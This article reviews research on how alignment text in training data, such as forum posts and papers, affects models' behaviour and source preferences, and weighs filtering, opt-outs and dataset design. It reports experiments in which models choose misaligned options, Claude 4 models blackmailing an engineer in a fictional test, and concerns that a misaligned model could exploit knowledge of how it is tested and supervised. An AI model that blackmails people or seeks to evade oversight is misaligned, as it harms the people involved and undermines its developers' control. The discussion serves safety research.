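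If a test uses real posts and papers with their correct labels, a difference in how much a model defers to them could still come from their subject matter. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had 11 models choose papers to cite from lists that hid the venues and gave false authors. The models still favoured many of the same papers, while eight human experts showed no similar agreement. The matched test therefore has to present each finding under every label.

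The wording and position of the note also need to stay the same. A prompt that begins "I read in a LessWrong post that…" brings in the user's opinion, which Kumar and Chopra showed can have a separate effect. They also found that Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the false claim was in a note next to the question, 41% when it was in a retrieved document, and 27% when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). To test how a search assistant treats sources, an auditor should put the claims in retrieved documents.

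Asking a model which source it trusts more does not reliably show which one it defers to. *Whose Facts Win?* compared models' answers to this question with their choices in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model stated a clear preference for one source but had clearly favoured the other in practice.

### Separating pretraining from post-training

A preference for journals may come from training on people's preferences rather than from the pretraining mix. This training is part of post-training, which turns a pretrained model, or base model, into a chatbot. The models in the three main studies had all been through some form of post-training, so the results can't show what pretraining alone taught them.

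Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps separate the two. A base model continues text and may not follow instructions, so the prompt should begin with a few solved questions that don't mention any sources. Both models should get the same text, without chat formatting. The table gives invented results and their most likely explanations.

| Preference for journals, base model (invented) | After post-training (invented) | Most likely explanation |
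|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11 points | Pretraining, including any midtraining, produced the preference |
| 1 point | 11 points | Post-training produced it, or made the model better at using labels |
| 10 points | 2 points | Pretraining produced it and post-training weakened it |

The notes about a source's past record can help interpret the middle row. If the base model follows a source that was right 95% of the time more often than one that was right 60%, it can use information about sources. Its lack of a preference for journals is then more likely to be real, and post-training is the better explanation for that row's result.

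Some evidence suggests that post-training affects which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues tested two chatbots built from the same Llama base model, one by Meta and the other by DeepSeek, and found markedly different source preferences. They did not test the base model and leave open where the preferences came from. Pradhan and Goley found that the post-training they examined made models rely more on methodological language but did not teach them to check the numbers. If several companies' versions of one base model all favoured journals, pretraining would be a more plausible cause, unless the companies had used similar preference data.

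When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for text that might explain which sources the model defers to. Khan and colleagues tried something similar for news, searching ten open datasets for the names of outlets together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The datasets were only stand-ins, because the developers of the 12 models have not published their own training data. Counting mentions also doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, so a search for LessWrong should sort mentions by whether they praise or criticize the site.

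The OLMo family is a good place to start among models with public training data, because *Whose Facts Win?* and Kumar and Chopra have both tested post-trained versions of it. Comparing OLMo with another open model would be weak evidence, because the two would differ in much more than their alignment text. A more informative experiment would train two copies of one OLMo base model further on the same documents, except that every remark about LessWrong's reliability would be removed from one copy's data. If the matched test then gave different results for the two copies, the remarks would be the likely cause, provided the results differed by more than they would for two copies trained on identical data in different orders.

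## Deciding what to change

Authors, forums and dataset builders can all influence how much alignment text a model trains on, and in what form. How much effort this deserves depends on whether such text changes a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues provide the main evidence that it can, but they did not compare forum posts with papers.

### An experiment with small models

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text before midtraining, and only the text about AI differed:

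- The unfiltered model trained on the data as it was.
- The filtered model trained without the documents that a keyword filter had flagged, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. Random repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The third model trained on the unfiltered data plus artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and misbehaves. These came to about 1% of its tokens.
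- The fourth trained on the unfiltered data plus a similar amount of text in which the AI behaves well.

Tice and colleagues made the filter broad because they wanted it to catch every example of misbehaving AI in a set of documents they had labelled by hand, some of them from LessWrong. It removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It also removed many texts about software, ecology and the military.

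They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and the rest from a textbook on AI safety. The artificial documents covered only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

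Finally, all four models went through the same post-training, which included general safety examples, and answered the questions again. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option.

| Model | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
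| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked far better than removing text about AI, and it also worked on the textbook questions. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained unfiltered model chose the misaligned option in 34% of the article questions, and the post-trained model with aligned examples did so in 9%. This gap was slightly wider than without the prompt.

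Filtering looks much less useful after post-training, when its advantage shrank to 4 points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

The documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly worse before post-training but, surprisingly, better than the unfiltered model afterwards. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only during midtraining, the model was still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, at 45% against 35% on the article questions.

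Aligned examples also worked when the researchers added them in the last 1% of training before post-training. Half a billion tokens of them brought the final rate down to 15%, almost as low as the 13% from about ten times as much text spread over the whole run. The examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They gave no protection when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice, which made all four models broadly misaligned.

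These were small models choosing between two options, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The safety examples in that post-training were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions covered topics such as deception and seeking power. Safety training on those topics might have narrowed the gaps.

The study also can't show whether forum posts or papers were responsible for any of this. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, and even the highest estimates for forum posts and papers in a mix of this size add up to less than 0.2% of that. A small amount of very relevant text could have had an outsized effect, but the study didn't train any model with only one of the two sources removed.

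### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents to midtrain a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on the aligned examples, another on the misaligned ones and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding, without safety training.

On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the copy trained without them, and neither kind was consistently ahead. The three copies had similar average scores when they worked as agents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well.

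Anthropic had more success with a different kind of text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. They mostly blame safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats and didn't prepare the models to act as agents. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model does what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of their tests when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

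Researchers trained a base model on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AI acting on those values. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment with chat transcripts, training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced misaligned actions from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also gave good reasons reduced them to about 3%.

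The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because their documents, later training and tests all differed. They suggest that an auditor should look at what alignment text says about how an AI should act and why, because the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to the text's effect.

### The debate over leaving alignment text out

Some researchers want to keep alignment text out of training data altogether. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Beren Millidge proposes removing documents that could teach a model about its own workings or about methods for detecting misaligned systems. The crudest version would drop LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv's machine-learning papers, since both the forums and the papers contain the information that worries him.

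There are two separate reasons to remove such text. The text might make a model expect AI to misbehave, which is the effect Tice and colleagues studied. It might also give an already misaligned model useful knowledge about how people test and supervise it.

There is fairly good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover reported a similar result in October 2026 after filtering out text about undermining safety measures. Their models had much less knowledge of that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

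A model trained on filtered data can still use what it reads later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models pretrained without text on biological threats could use such information when it was in the prompt. An assistant that searches the web could likewise open a LessWrong post that developers had filtered out of its training data. Supporters of filtering reply that developers can test a model without internet access, and that a model is easier to catch if it has to look up a strategy and reason about it openly.

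Removing a behaviour seems to be harder than removing knowledge. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting the fine-tuning examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. For two traits, dropping a small set of prompts did not work, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the answers did. They studied fine-tuning, so their results are only a warning for people who filter pretraining data.

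The main objection to exclusion is that people want help from models that understand AI safety. In comments on their forum announcement, Tice and colleagues wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. They feared that filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would harm automated alignment research and advice to policymakers. Other critics doubt that exclusion would achieve much, because a system capable of taking over the world could work out the relevant ideas itself.

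The debate has since moved towards narrower filters. Tice, who posts as Cam, now thinks it plausible that developers should remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the data of potentially dangerous models. Tice admits in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Such a filter would leave most alignment text in place, including general arguments about what AI systems might want. It would probably affect experimental papers and technical forum posts more than philosophical essays.

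### What forums can do

Blocking Common Crawl's crawler would keep only some copies of a forum's posts out of training sets. The digital rights group EFF points out that a block also makes a site's text unavailable for Common Crawl's other uses, many of which have nothing to do with AI. If forums were the only sites to block crawlers, the alignment text in future training sets would shift towards papers, and so towards experiments and away from theory.

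An opt-out for single posts would do less damage. One LessWrong member has asked for a box that authors could tick before publishing. Ticking it would add a request that crawlers ignore the post and would mark the text for removal. The mark could be a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that dataset builders can search for. Unlike a rule in robots.txt, it can stay with the text when someone copies the post to another site.

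Other members doubt that AI companies respect either signal. Some commercial models have reproduced a well-known canary string, so the filters evidently missed at least some text containing it. Critics also worry that authors would trust the box too much and publish things they would otherwise keep private. The member who proposed the box replied that authors should use it only for posts they would publish anyway, and that marked posts would be easier to remove later even if companies ignore the mark today.

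European copyright law may give some opt-out signals more force. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that an opt-out from data mining under EU law has to be machine-readable. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers, so a forum still has no single signal that it can expect every crawler to recognise.

A forum that wants models to learn from its posts could offer the posts as a bulk download. Dataset builders would then get complete text with intact formulas, and each post could come with its author, date, score and corrections. LessWrong would probably need its authors' permission to release such a collection under an open licence. The collection might still be too small to interest the builders of a large pretraining mix, but it would make more difference in midtraining.

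### What authors can do

Publishing the same work as a post and a paper, both under a CC BY licence, gives it the most ways to enter a training set. Referees' comments may also improve the paper, and each version can reach people who would never see the other.

The opening of a post deserves the most care. Some quality classifiers seem to score a long text by its opening and to give higher scores to an encyclopedic style, so it makes sense to state the main claim plainly at the start and leave any anecdote for later. This also helps human readers. Nobody has tested this approach on alignment posts.

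Other changes protect the meaning of a text after extraction:

- Put the date, the type of work and any doubts in full sentences near the start, not in headings or short notes.
- Explain in words what an important formula shows.
- Correct a mistake in the sentence that contains it, not in a separate note.

An author who thinks an idea is dangerous for models to learn can keep it off the web. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an EA Forum post, recommends sending new ideas about how AI could cause harm only to people who can act on them. It concedes that researchers outside the leading groups would then know less about the most serious risks, and that those groups would lose the benefit of open discussion. It also gives reasons to be less worried. One is that the experiment that prompted its concern used a huge amount of training text to get its main results.

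Some people instead write text for models to be trained on. The Hyperstition project assembled hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues used some of them. In their tests, fiction worked less well than short documents about the exact situations in the test questions, perhaps because so much of each story was plot and scenery. Fiction can still be effective in some settings, since Anthropic's stories did reduce misaligned behaviour.

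One writer probably can't change a model's character this way. A hundred essays of 3,000 words come to about 400,000 tokens. Kutasov and colleagues used 14 million tokens in their smaller experiment with stories, 35 times as much, and the model trained on them in one concentrated stage. The essays would be spread through a pretraining mix of several trillion tokens, where they would have far less influence. A single author has a better chance of teaching a model an argument, particularly if other people discuss it in their own words.

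Writing for models may also be risky. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, Variengien (2026) speculates that a very capable model could recognise text meant to improve its character and come to distrust the developers who planted it. He presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a finding. If he is right, honest essays written for human readers would be safer training material than large numbers of artificial success stories.

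### What dataset builders can do

A builder can have much more effect than an author or a forum. Documents seem to affect behaviour most when they come late in training, so builders should be most careful during midtraining about adding alignment text that mainly describes failures. However, the harmful documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took up about eight times the share that StampyAI's whole collection would have in a 100-billion-token midtraining mix. They also showed AI systems choosing to misbehave, whereas most alignment papers analyse such behaviour and look for ways to prevent it.

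The safest approach is to run a small experiment first. A builder could write up each of a set of findings as both a forum post and a paper with the same content, then train one copy of a base model on the posts, another on the papers, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. Comparing the copies' behaviour and source preferences would separate the effect of format from the effect of the ideas. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, and adding documents to an existing model would be much cheaper.

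Changing the quality threshold for a whole format is a clumsy way to include more forum posts. The FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps 11% of the text from personal blogs and 31% of that from nonfiction essays. Raising the rate for blogs to 31% would let in about 9 billion more tokens of blog text from the 200-billion-token sample that Wettig and colleagues studied, hardly any of it about alignment. A list of sites or a subject classifier would find the relevant posts with much less unrelated text.

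Removal also works better by subject than by site. Blocking LessWrong would leave the same ideas in papers, news stories and mirrors, and it would discard thousands of posts about other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document, so a post with one sensitive paragraph could stay in the dataset. The method still worked with some incorrect labels if the model had enough training, and developers could still train the filtered models to behave well on the removed subject.

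Whatever documents they include, builders should store each one's address, date and version in separate fields. This takes little effort and doesn't affect what the model learns. Auditors can then count forum posts and papers directly, and later developers can decide whether to add any of these details to the training text.

### The trade-offs

A forum post makes an idea public long before peer review could, but a mistake in the first version can stay in training sets after the author corrects it. This risk is greatest for surprising experimental results, which further runs may overturn. It is smaller for conceptual arguments, because readers can check the reasoning and referees may have less to add.

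Builders must choose between diversity and reliability. Forums contain theoretical arguments, criticism and negative results that never become papers, but also confident claims that nobody has checked. Selecting posts by karma would remove some of the worst ones but favour views that are popular on the site. A builder could include well-argued posts on both sides of a dispute and avoid repeating any of them so often that one community's opinion looks like a consensus.

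Whether to add source labels is the hardest choice to judge. Putting a site's name in front of its documents can help a model learn from them, but it could also teach the model to give a source more or less weight than it deserves. If journal articles are usually right about experiments, a model that learns to give weight to the label "journal" may give the same weight to those journals' predictions about future AI, which could be no more accurate than a forum's. A label such as "three referees checked the methods" or "another team repeated the experiment" would describe the evidence more accurately than the name of a venue. Forum posts could have these labels too, but only if someone reviewed their methods or repeated their experiments.
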